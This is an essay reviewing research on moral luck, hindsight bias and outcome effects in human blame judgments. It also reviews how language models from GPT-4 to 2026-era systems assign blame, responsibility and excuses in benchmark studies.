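Psychologists have known for decades that outcomes affect how people judge decisions when they consider one case at a time. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a repeat of this experiment. On a scale from −3 for a very bad decision to 3 for an excellent one, the average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The stated risk of death was 8% in the successful version and 2% in the fatal one, so the physician whose patient died had, if anything, made the better decision. Participants who read the fatal version still thought on average that operating had been correct, but they were less sure of it.

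Kneer and Machery examined whether people still make such differences in judgment after comparing the two cases. In their main story, Anna is filling a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes he will, and goes to answer the phone. When she returns five minutes later, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but returns to find her son still standing where she left him.

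In the first experiment, each participant read about only one of the mothers. Kneer and Machery excluded people who failed simple attention and comprehension checks, which left 196. These participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was, how impermissible her action was and how much punishment she deserved. In the second experiment, another 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

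| Judgment | Outcome effect, one story each (*d*) | Outcome effect, both stories (*d*) | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read both stories still blamed Anna and Beth slightly differently on average, but only because about one person in eight gave them different ratings. People disagreed much more about punishment. When Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people to compare the mothers directly, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment.

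A second story gave similar results. A toymaker doesn't test paint bought from a company that has had problems with lead. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is safe. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 55% gave them equal punishment. Most people also rejected moral luck as a general principle, including in a separate survey that asked about it without a story.

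Kneer and Machery conclude that there is hardly a puzzle to solve, because on reflection most people don't have the conflicting intuitions about Sally and John that philosophers had assumed nearly everyone has. Kneer and Machery also see nothing puzzling in letting punishment depend on consequences.

The participants who gave equal ratings still gave Anna more punishment than Beth. This counts against the objection that they guessed the experiment's purpose, because the two stories differed only in the ending, and rated them equally to look consistent. A wish to look consistent would have affected the punishment ratings too. A better objection is that a majority can be wrong. If luck does affect what people deserve, a survey can't refute that, although it does remove one of the main reasons for believing it.

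People also rarely get to make these comparisons in ordinary life. The daughter of the patient who died knows only about the night the nurse was absent and her father died. Nobody gives her a matching story in which he slept until morning. She is in the same position as the participants who read only about Anna, who did blame the unlucky mother more.

### From the outcome to the blame

Kneer and Machery trace the single-story effect to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how probable an event was once we know that it happened. When people hear that a child drowned, they think an accident was likely all along. They then conclude that the mother should have seen it coming, so she was negligent and deserves more blame.

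In a test of this, 566 people each read about one mother and rated either the wrongness of her action or the punishment she deserved. Average wrongness was 6.00 for Anna and 5.17 for Beth, and average punishment was 4.60 and 3.15. Participants who read about Anna then put the probability of an accident at 59%, against 47% for those who read about Beth. Even the lower figure seems far too high for a drowning, though some people may have counted a bumped head as an accident. The Anna group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, by 5.72 to 5.18, but not that she had actually known or believed it.

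In the toymaker story, this chain accounted for nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame. Once Kneer and Machery controlled for probability and negligence, the outcome no longer significantly affected blame or wrongness, though it still affected punishment directly.

The order of the questions weakens this evidence. Participants judged the mother first and rated her negligence afterwards, so some may have chosen a negligence rating that fitted the blame they already felt. Alicke's culpable control model predicts this, and the statistics cannot rule it out. However, a person looking for reasons to condemn Anna could just as easily have decided that she knew about the danger, and participants didn't do this.

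A later project provides better evidence for the first link. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten preregistered experiments with a total of 2,043 people, which found that harmful outcomes made harm seem more probable in retrospect. In one experiment, two groups read the same story with different endings, one harmful and one in which nothing happened. Participants estimated the probability of harm before they read the ending, and the two groups gave similar estimates. After reading it, the group that learned of a harm gave higher probabilities than the other group, even though they had estimated the probability only moments earlier. They also gave higher ratings of negligence, blame and punishment. The differences ranged from moderate to large, with *d* up to 0.83.

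When Kneer and Skoczeń showed participants both endings, most of the differences became small, but the differences in blame and punishment did not. In the case of Anna and Beth, by contrast, blame became nearly equal. Kneer and Skoczeń's result suggests that some people blame an agent more for a worse outcome even when they can see that the risk was the same.

Courts nearly always judge negligence after someone has been harmed, and legal training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent hindsight bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges showed the bias in a criminal case.

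People can sometimes be right to revise their estimate of a risk after learning the outcome. Suppose an observer is unsure how dangerous it is to leave a two-year-old by a filling bath, and thinks the chance of drowning is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The observer's overall estimate is then 5.5%. If the child drowns, the 10% figure becomes ten times as likely as the 1% figure, and the estimate rises to about 9.2%. If nothing happens, the estimate falls only slightly, to about 5.3%. Reasonable people who hear different endings can therefore reach different estimates of the risk.

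But the observer learned this from the drowning, and Anna had to decide before it happened. The observer can reasonably conclude that the situation was more dangerous than they had realised, but needs a further argument to conclude that Anna should have realised it. Kneer and Machery treat the single-story effect as an error because, they point out, law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of the act.

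Hindsight bias can be a serious error when nobody could have foreseen the harm, because it undermines the excuse "You couldn't have known". After the death, somebody will remember that the liquid in the mislabelled ampoule looked a little cloudy. The bias should matter less in the forced choice, where the nurse's defence doesn't rest on ignorance. Even there, if the patient the nurse saved dies the next morning, people may start to think that the nurse went to the wrong bed.

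### Outcome or carelessness?

Fiery Cushman explains the effect of outcomes differently. In his two-process model, people evaluate an agent's intentions and beliefs through one mental process and the harm the agent caused through another. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the first process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. The two processes conflict in an accident, when the agent causes harm without meaning to. In one of Cushman's 2008 vignettes, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class. Participants assigned her substantially more blame and punishment when she unintentionally burned her partner's hand than when nobody got hurt, but they did not judge her action more wrong.

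The vignette doesn't mention whether Jenny took any precautions. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, argue that readers fill this gap by assuming that a person who causes an accident was careless, unless they learn otherwise, and was more careless when the result is worse. Readers would then be giving Jenny the extra blame for not offering her partner a pair of gloves.

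The obvious test is to tell people how careful the agent was. Nobes and Martin (2022) did this in *They Should Have Known Better*, using a story from Martin and Cushman's earlier work. Cynthia is driving home and steers through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. Depending on the version, the pile contains either some sticks or two hidden children, who die. In the original experiment, 94% of participants wanted to punish Cynthia when the children died, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison. When she hit only sticks, 85% wanted no punishment.

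Nobes and Martin gave each of 343 people one of eight versions of this story. The pile contained either sticks or children, and the text described Cynthia as reckless, negligent or not negligent, or didn't mention her level of care. Her carelessness affected blame far more than the outcome did. Partial eta squared, the usual measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.31 for carelessness and 0.02 for the outcome. The outcome affected blame mostly because participants thought Cynthia was more negligent when the children died. When the text didn't mention her level of care, participants blamed her about as much as when it called her negligent, which supports the claim that people assume carelessness.

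For punishment the order was reversed, with 0.56 for the outcome and 0.15 for carelessness. About 5% of participants would have jailed a negligent or reckless Cynthia for at least a few weeks when she hit only sticks, compared with 80% when she killed the children. Of the 41 people who read the version in which she killed the children but was not negligent, 14 still wanted to send her to jail. An agent who could not reasonably have foreseen a death may therefore escape most of the blame and still face demands for punishment.

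Research on another story is harder to interpret. A man called Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs and kills a stranger in his daughter's bedroom, who turns out to be either a burglar or an innocent friend of the family. In 1989 Alicke and Davis found that when Garmess used a gun, people blamed him more for killing the friend than the burglar, with average ratings of 5.78 and 3.61 on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1992 Enzle and Hawkins reported that the difference disappeared if he used a baseball bat, which people consider less negligent than a gun. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis then found a difference with both weapons. When Nobes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 people, the victim's identity affected blame with the bat but had no detectable effect with the gun, the reverse of what Enzle and Hawkins had found.

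So it is still unclear exactly how carelessness and outcome combine to produce blame, but the results for punishment are more consistent. Nobes and colleagues found that outcome affected punishment more than blame, as Kneer and Machery had found with the mothers and the toymakers.

These findings support part of Cushman's model. The harm itself seems to matter more when people judge punishment than when they judge wrongness. But judgments of blame were closer to judgments of wrongness than the model predicts. Wording may explain part of the disagreement. Cushman told Kneer and Machery that his questions had used the word "blame", whereas theirs used "blameworthy", and unpublished results suggested that "blame" is more sensitive to outcomes. Nobes and colleagues also asked about blameworthiness, so their experiments don't settle this. People may therefore judge the nurse more harshly when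 asked whether the nurse is "to blame" rather than "blameworthy".

Malle's Path Model also implies that outcomes affect blame mainly through what they suggest about the agent. I think the evidence shows roughly this for ordinary blame.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) is the main early test of outcome effects in language models. For the expanded 2024 version, the researchers repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, among others, on four chat-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b and Google's Gemini Pro. All four came out in 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

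In each run of the first experiment, a model first estimated how likely the harm was. It then received one of the two endings, together with its own earlier answers, and rated the probability of the harm, how much reason the agent had to expect it, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. The models had to reply only with numbers, without explaining their reasoning.

Almeida and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model, but many were unusable because the model gave the wrong number of ratings or none at all. They kept 99 answers from GPT-4, 77 from Claude 2.1, 54 from Llama 2 and 28 from Gemini Pro. They had to correct some of these. For example, when Llama 2 or Gemini Pro gave a number such as 60 on a seven-point scale, the researchers counted it as a 6.

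The outcome significantly changed all six ratings in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. In Gemini Pro it changed only the two ratings of probability, but there were too few usable answers to conclude much about the model. The significant effects ranged from *d* = 1.43 to 5.97, whereas the largest effect in people had been 0.83. For Claude 2.1, the effect was 4.47 on blame and 5.77 on negligence.

These numbers partly reflect how little the models' answers varied. Cohen's *d* divides a difference by the spread of the ratings, and ratings vary much more between people than between runs of the same model. The average spread within a condition was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. A difference that would give a *d* of 0.83 in people would give about 1.5 with the models' average spread. That could explain the smaller effects but probably not the largest, although the spread on any one question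 may have been well below the average. A hundred runs of Claude 2.1 also come from one system, so they cannot be treated like answers from a hundred independent people.

The results for Llama 2 may be unreliable because its estimates already differed between the two conditions (*d* = 0.60) before it had received either ending, when the questions were still identical. This difference may be chance. Almeida and colleagues also had to discard almost half of the runs, which could have created the difference if the model failed to answer properly more often after some combinations of estimate and ending than after others.

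In the second experiment, the models saw both endings before giving any ratings, which usually makes people more even-handed. GPT-4 became even-handed about the risk, putting the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable answers. Its ratings of recklessness and negligence didn't differ significantly between the endings either, but it still gave clearly more blame and punishment for the bad outcome.

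Claude 2.1 also rated the probability about equally. Its effects on recklessness and negligence shrank to between 1.7 and 2, which is still very large by human standards. Its effect on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37, and on punishment from 2.86 to 5.62. In Llama 2, nearly all the differences grew. Gemini Pro showed no significant differences, but only 27 of its answers were usable.

GPT-4's answers don't fit the explanation that Kneer and Machery proposed for people. The model rated the two agents as equally negligent and the harm as equally likely but still gave one of them more blame, so the extra blame did not come from a higher estimate of the risk. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants showed a milder version of the same pattern.

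Simply comparing average ratings would have missed most of this. In the second experiment, every model's averages had a correlation above 0.82 with people's, but a model can rank its answers in nearly the same order as people do and still add far more blame for bad luck.

### What is known about newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how outcomes affect blame in current models. Recent work does cover hindsight, the first step from outcome to blame. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested several models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at a low and a high setting.

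The three models first estimated how likely each result was. In separate conversations, they were told that one of the results had happened, then asked to ignore this and estimate its probability from the situation alone. Ordinary hindsight bias would make the second estimates higher, but they were slightly lower on average, as if the models had overcorrected. Jhang had planned to test for a rise and reports the fall only as a description. The cause is uncertain, partly because the situations come from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data.

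Without the instruction to ignore the result, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting were 0.85 points higher. These differences are relative to the lowered estimates the models gave with the instruction, so they don't show that either model overestimated.

Jhang cites a less reassuring 2026 paper by Matsuura and colleagues, which found shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared clinical timelines. These timelines are closer to the nurse's case than short everyday situations are. People who ask a chatbot about a patient's death also don't usually tell it to ignore the outcome.

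A model with no hindsight bias might still blame the unlucky nurse more than the lucky one. In 2024, GPT-4 did much the same after giving both agents identical odds.

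## Do language models notice that a harm could not have been avoided?

A model that assigns more blame for bad luck may still assign less when nothing could have saved the patient. To do this, it would have to recognise from the story that the death was unavoidable, and then reduce the blame for that reason. It might overlook that the second patient was beyond help, or mention this in its reasoning and still blame the nurse just as much.

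The most direct test would measure the excuse effect in language models, as Buckwalter and Turri did in people with the story of the drowning girl. The main studies of language models have measured slightly different things, such as whether models judge an act permissible, how they divide blame between two people, or how often their verdicts match an expert's.

### GPT-4 and older models

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Sixty-two were about whether somebody had acted permissibly, and the rest were about causes. Two experts marked each story for the factors the original researchers had studied. For the moral stories, these included whether the agent used physical force, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether it was avoidable or inevitable. In one story with an inevitable harm, a teenager is about to set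 off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in the building, and the agent can save the others by killing him first.

Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. Nie and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to inevitability by taking the average share of "yes" answers across the inevitable stories and subtracting the average across the avoidable ones. If an average of 60% of people had approved of the act in the inevitable stories and 45% in the avoidable ones, the weight would have been 0.15. The same subtraction gives a weight for each model.

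ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 rated causing an inevitable harm as much more permissible than the other models did, most of which were smaller or older. Changing the prompt made little difference. But the inevitable and avoidable harms appeared in different stories, and with only 62 stories in total, the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how many lives the agent could save. Those differences could explain some of the apparent effect of inevitability.

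The models' explanations give a little evidence about which step goes wrong. For each of four models, Nie and colleagues took ten moral stories on which the model disagreed with people, and checked whether its explanation got the facts right. GPT-4 misstated the facts in none of its ten, while text-curie-001, a much weaker model, misstated them in three. GPT-4 seems to have understood what happened in these stories but weighed it differently than people did. It matched the prevailing human answer, which could be yes, no or ambiguous, on only 41.9% of the moral stories.

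*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of unmatched stories by using several versions of each one. The researchers began with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the agent's action to the harm. To make the harm inevitable, they added an outside cause with its own arrow to the harm, so the harm would happen even without the action. GPT-4 then turned the diagram into sentences, which the researchers combined into eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. They called the resulting 400 items OffTheRails.

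In one item, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park. The work will improve the park's facilities, but residents will lose a place they love for a while. Two versions differ only in what would happen if Noor left the park alone:

- *Avoidable.* The residents would not lose the park or suffer the disappointment.
- *Inevitable.* Both "would still happen because of a city mandate for construction".

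In both versions, Noor goes ahead with the renovation.

One hundred people rated items from ten of the scenarios, all with mild harms because severe harm had masked the effects of other factors in earlier work. Their average permissibility rating was 0.24 lower when the harm was avoidable than when it was inevitable (95% credible interval 0.18 to 0.31), and their average rating of how far the agent intended the harm was 0.33 higher (0.25 to 0.41). Whether the harm was a means or a side effect made a smaller difference, 0.09 for permissibility and 0.19 for intention. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated the same scenarios, and their average ratings shifted in the same direction as people's on both questions.

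The result for intention is odd, because Noor has the same plan in both versions. Perhaps people reason that someone who causes an avoidable disappointment must have been willing to cause it, whereas Noor's decision to go ahead reveals less if the residents were going to lose the park anyway. Inevitability would then affect how people judge the agent as well as the act.

So by 2024 at least two models responded to inevitability when a story stated it outright. People who ask a chatbot about a death rarely say that it was unavoidable. The nurse may not know that the second patient could not have been saved, and the daughter may not believe it. The models also rated whether an act was permissible, which is closer to judging whether it was justified than whether someone was to blame.

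### Sharing blame for a joint failure

After most real failures, a judge has to work out what each person could have done. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, gave ten models a simple version of this task. Two game show contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10 and uses some percentage of it, called effort. A contestant's force is strength multiplied by effort, and the box lifts if their combined force is at least its weight.

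Suppose the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. One makes 20% effort and the other 60%, so their forces are 1 and 3, and the lift fails. If the partner's force had stayed the same, the first contestant would have needed 40% effort to lift the box, and the second 80%. The researchers turn this into a probability by imagining that one contestant tries harder, with every higher level of effort equally likely. The lift would then succeed about 76% of the time for the first contestant and about 53% for the second. By this measure, the first contestant was better able to prevent the failure.

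The researchers compared seven formulas for dividing the blame. The one that best fits people's answers averages two quantities, first how little effort the contestant made, and second how easily the contestant could have changed the result, offset by how easily the partner could have. Most of the models' answers fit a cruder formula that gives more blame to contestants who exert less force. For failed lifts, *Actual or counterfactual?* reports that GPT-4's blame correlated at 0.71 with the force formula and 0.34 with the one that fits people best.

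*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, a companion paper by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, shows the difference between people and models most clearly with matched contestants. When two contestants made the same effort and failed, people blamed them about equally, but GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 blamed the weaker one more. When the two used the same force, the models blamed them about equally, but people put more blame on the stronger one, who had not tried as hard.

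A judge who assigns blame by force alone will miss that a contestant was unable to do more. Suppose two partners try to lift a box that weighs 5. One has a strength of 2 and makes full effort, while the other has a strength of 10 and makes 20% effort. Both exert a force of 2, so the judge blames them equally. But the weaker partner could have done nothing more, whereas the pair would have lifted the box if the stronger one had made 30% effort.

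The models' ratings were much closer to people's when the lift succeeded and the question was about credit. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for credit and 0.46 for blame. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have been a success than how a success could have been a failure. Successes may instead be an easier test. GPT-4's credit ratings correlated at 0.82 with the force formula and 0.79 with the formula that best fits people's ratings, so a model could match people's credit ratings without considering what anyone might have done differently.

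All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to give a number without working through the problem first. Within each company's range, the larger models' judgments of failures tended to be closer to people's. The smallest models could be badly wrong, and GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to give more blame to the contestant who had lifted more. Newer models that reason before answering could easily calculate what each contestant might have done, but they would still have to treat it as relevant to blame.

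### A benchmark for responsibility and blame

The most detailed test so far appeared in October 2026. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, built a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, from the theories of Shaver, Weiner and Malle and colleagues. It describes each person in a story by five dimensions, each of which is present, absent or unspecified:

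- *Intention.* The person performed the action deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result.
- *Voluntariness.* The person acted freely, and not under a threat, an order or strong pressure.
- *Foreknowledge.* The person knew that the harm could follow, or should have foreseen it.
- *Controllability.* The person had the practical means, skill or opportunity to prevent the harm.
- *Obligation.* The person had a duty to prevent it.

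Unavoidable harm mostly concerns controllability. In the Path Model, being able to prevent something includes being able to foresee it, but Yu and colleagues count foresight separately. The nurse's different defences therefore fall under different dimensions. Controllability was absent if the second patient was beyond help, foreknowledge was absent if the drug was mislabelled, and voluntariness was absent if the nurse was following a superior's order.

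The forced choice is harder to classify. The nurse could have saved the second patient, but only by leaving the first to die. Marking controllability as present would be literally correct, but it would leave out the nurse's whole defence.

One of the stories takes place during an artillery exercise. A general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A, but the platoon leader and a soldier do. The platoon leader orders the soldier to strike A, and the workers are injured. Separate questions cover how far each of the three people should be held responsible and how far each should be blamed. The possible answers are "high", "medium", "low" and "no".

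The choice of buildings matters because the platoon leader could have spared the workers without disobeying anyone. The general had the authority to prevent the injuries but didn't know about the danger, while the soldier knew but was under orders. On most accounts, the platoon leader deserves the most blame.

Yu and colleagues wrote several hundred such stories from eleven templates, which include a traffic accident, a drowning and a laboratory accident. They took others from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite these posts in the third person. Every story exists in Chinese and English.

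Two experts in social psychology answered the questions independently, without seeing the dimension values or any model's answers. They agreed on 86.8% of the 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues kept only those 7,639.

A model's score therefore measures how often it agrees with two specialists on questions where they agreed with each other. The specialists also had written instructions to consider whether the person could have acted otherwise, with an explanation that lack of control can lower blame. Members of the public might excuse people less consistently.

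### How well the models did

Yu and colleagues tested 32 models with four prompts each. The best, Grok-4.3, matched the experts' answer exactly on 58.00% of the questions. Its average rank correlation with the experts was 0.627, where 1 means the model put the people in a story in the same order as the experts and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

Most models matched the experts less often on blame than on responsibility, with averages of 39.82% for blame and 43.10% for responsibility. Grok-4.3 did better on blame. Rank correlations were higher for blame, averaging 0.400 compared with 0.348 for responsibility. The two measures can differ because a model can get the order right and every level wrong. If the experts assigned "high" blame to the platoon leader, "medium" to the soldier and "low" to the general, a model that answered "medium", "low" and "no" would have a perfect rank correlation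 and no exact matches. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing a level of blame requires finer judgments about severity and mitigating circumstances.

These averages are not impressive. On test samples from the same benchmark, always choosing the most common answer about responsibility would be correct about 41% of the time. For blame, a simple rule that combined the five dimension values matched the experts' answers on 46.91% of a test sample, more often than the average model did. But the rule had an advantage because the researchers gave it the correct values, while the models had to work them out from the story.

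The average is low partly because many of the models were very small. The nine models that the researchers accessed through their developers' services averaged 52.59% on blame. Most of these were cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so their developers' strongest models may do better. Among the 23 models that the researchers ran themselves, agreement rose with size.

One of the four prompts told the model to analyse all five dimensions before answering, including whether the person could have prevented the harm. Average agreement was 41.93% with this prompt and 40.45% when the model had to answer immediately. Telling the model to think step by step produced slightly higher agreement than either, at 43.13%. Prompting a model to consider whether the person had an excuse does not seem to help it much in judging how good that excuse is.

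### When the person could not have prevented the harm

The appendices to the benchmark paper give separate results for people who could have prevented the harm and people who could not. The table shows how often five of the models matched the experts.

| Model | Responsibility, could not prevent | Responsibility, could prevent | Blame, could not prevent | Blame, could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
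| Grok-4.3 | 46.6% | 61.8% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Step-3.7-flash | 47.4% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 41.4% | 58.5% | 50.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.1% | 60.8% | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.1% | 62.3% | 37.0% | 54.9% |

All five models matched the experts less often on responsibility when the person could not have prevented the harm. The models differed much more on blame. When the harm was unpreventable, GPT-5-mini's agreement with the experts fell by almost 18 percentage points, Grok-4.3's hardly changed, and Step-3.7-flash's rose. Some similar models can therefore handle whatever makes these cases difficult for GPT-5-mini.

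The figures count GPT-5-mini's mismatches with the experts without giving their direction, so they don't show whether it blames people for things they couldn't help. It may do so. When the experts' answer is "no", a model can only err towards too much blame, and this answer is probably common for people who couldn't have prevented the harm. But models can also be too lenient. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of judgments about patients, models without a reasoning stage held patients less responsible for their diseases than people did.

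The two groups of questions also differ in other ways. Templates about people with no special relationship supply 73% of the questions in the constructed part of the benchmark. They vary only intention and foreknowledge, and each character's role fixes whether they could have prevented the harm. Comparing characters who could and couldn't prevent the harm therefore partly means comparing, say, a driver with a passer-by. Controllability does vary in the stories about supervisors and chains of command. Comparing average blame between matched versions of those stories could give an estimate of any excuse effect, but Yu and colleagues report agreement with the experts instead.

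GPT-5-mini also agreed with the experts about blame much less often when the person could not have foreseen the harm. It matched them on 35.5% of these questions, compared with 59.9% when the person could have foreseen it. Agreement was almost the same for people who acted freely (55.7%) and people who acted under pressure (56.2%). The model therefore seems to have more trouble with inability and ignorance than with orders and threats, although the same caution about comparing different stories applies.

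A model may also find it harder to compare the responsibility of a nurse and the superior who gave the order than to compare two careless drivers. GPT-5-mini's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.645 in stories about people with no special relationship and 0.303 in stories about commanders and subordinates. The experts agreed with each other less often about responsibility in chains of command, so part of the difficulty is in the cases themselves.

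### Looking inside the models

A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might have learned that soldiers in stories usually get less blame than officers, without considering what either could have done. Yu and colleagues therefore examined the internal states of five small models, whose sizes are given here in parameters (adjustable numbers): Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion), two Qwen3 models (about 4 and 8 billion) and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (about 1.5 billion).

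A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses.

1. The model reads a story, reasons step by step and reaches the point where its next word will be the verdict. The researchers record its state at that point.
2. They train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the state whether the dimension is present. The probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
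3. They test the probe on new stories. For the constructed stories, they train it on seven types of event and test it on the eighth, so it can't succeed just by remembering what a drowning story looks like.
4. The probe's weights define a direction, the change in the state that most increases the probability of "present". The researchers remove what this direction shares with the probes for the other dimensions.
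5. They push the model's state along this direction, or the opposite way, and let it produce its verdict. If *z* is the original state and *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of one, the new state is *z* + 8*v* or *z* − 8*v*.
6. They check whether the verdict has moved as the theories predict. A push towards "could have prevented it" should raise blame, and a push away from it should lower blame.

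A large enough push in any direction might change a verdict, so the researchers compared each result with the original verdict, the verdict after a push of the same size in a random direction, and the verdict after a push based on a probe trained on shuffled labels. A dimension passed at a given layer only if, in all three comparisons, the verdict moved as predicted in clearly more than half of the questions.

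The probes usually detected the dimensions at better than chance (50%). They were most accurate for intention and obligation, at close to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. These two dimensions also affected the verdicts most reliably. Both affected judgments of responsibility and blame in all five models at the layers 60% and 80% of the way through the model. Voluntariness had an effect in every model at some of the middle layers. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability had an effect least often, and only at scattered layers.

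In these models, the verdict depends partly on whether a person meant to act and whether they had a duty. Researchers showed this by changing the models' internal state and observing that the verdict changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between stories and answers. There is much weaker evidence that the verdict depends on whether the person could have prevented the harm.

Yu and colleagues point out that a model that fails the test may still take controllability into account. The test is demanding because a push that leaves the verdict at "medium" counts as a failure even if it made "high" more likely. The probe may also have found a poor direction. In most of the constructed stories, controllability depends on a character's role, so the probe could have learned to recognise the role instead.

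Timing could also matter. The researchers push the state after the model has written out its reasoning. If the model has already concluded that the soldier had no way to save the workers, a small change just before the verdict may be too late to reverse that conclusion. The researchers also tried pushing at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Some verdicts moved as predicted, especially in the Llama models, but the results were uneven.

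A model's verdicts can respond to the right considerations and still usually be wrong. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation, but it matched the experts on only about 16% of the questions about blame, which is worse than picking one of the four answers at random. The strongest models in the benchmark match the experts far more often. It is unknown whether they do so by keeping better track of what a person could have prevented, because the largest model that Yu and colleagues probed had only 8 billion parameters.

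## How do models treat an excuse told by the person who wants to be excused?

The artillery story includes what the general, the platoon leader and the soldier each knew. But a nurse who asks a chatbot "Was it my fault?" may write only "I had no choice". That is a fair summary if the nurse was forced to choose through no fault of their own, but if the nurse created the dilemma by spending an hour away from the ward, it leaves out that hour.

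Researchers who study such one-sided accounts keep the narrator's own words, and most use the Reddit forum where Yu and colleagues found some of their stories.

### A forum for asking who was wrong

On the forum, which is called "Am I the Asshole?", members answer each narrator with one of five verdicts:

- *The narrator is at fault* ("You're the Asshole").
- *The other person is at fault* ("Not the Asshole").
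- *Everyone is at fault* ("Everyone Sucks Here").
- *No one is at fault* ("No Assholes Here").
- *More information needed.*

Members also vote on the replies, and the verdict in the top-scoring reply becomes the official one.

"No one is at fault" is the forum's closest verdict to a finding of unavoidable harm, and it is the right verdict on the nurse's forced choice. "Not the Asshole" would put the fault on the other person under the forum's rules, here a patient whose heart stopped, even though it sounds just as kind. "No one is at fault" matches unavoidable harm only roughly, because it also fits a misunderstanding that either person could easily have prevented. The forum has no verdict for someone who was at fault but had mitigating circumstances.

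Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 posts to seven models, all now old. Each model chose a verdict and explained it in a paragraph. The models judged every post three times, except for GPT-4, which judged each one twice because of cost. The researchers used the repeated judgments to measure how well each model agreed with itself. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

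| Judge | Share of posts where no one was at fault | Agreement with itself (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | about 2% | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.06% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku | at most 4.8% | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | at most 4.6% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 0.41 |

The figures for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 are upper limits, because the paper gives only each model's shares for the two most common verdicts. The GPT-4 figure of 0.06% is doubtful, because the printed shares for that model add up to only 88%. It may be a misprint for 6%.

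The nurse's chance of hearing that nobody was at fault would have depended heavily on which of these models they asked. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2% of posts, while Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the other person in almost nine out of ten. Agreement between any two models was at most 0.33, and GPT-4 agreed most with the forum, at 0.34.

Asking the same chatbot again would rarely have exposed the problem, because GPT-4 and Claude Haiku usually repeated their verdicts. A user could easily mistake that repetition for confirmation. Asking several models would have helped more, because the share of forum members who blamed the narrator rose with the number of models that did. The same was true of verdicts that cleared the narrator.

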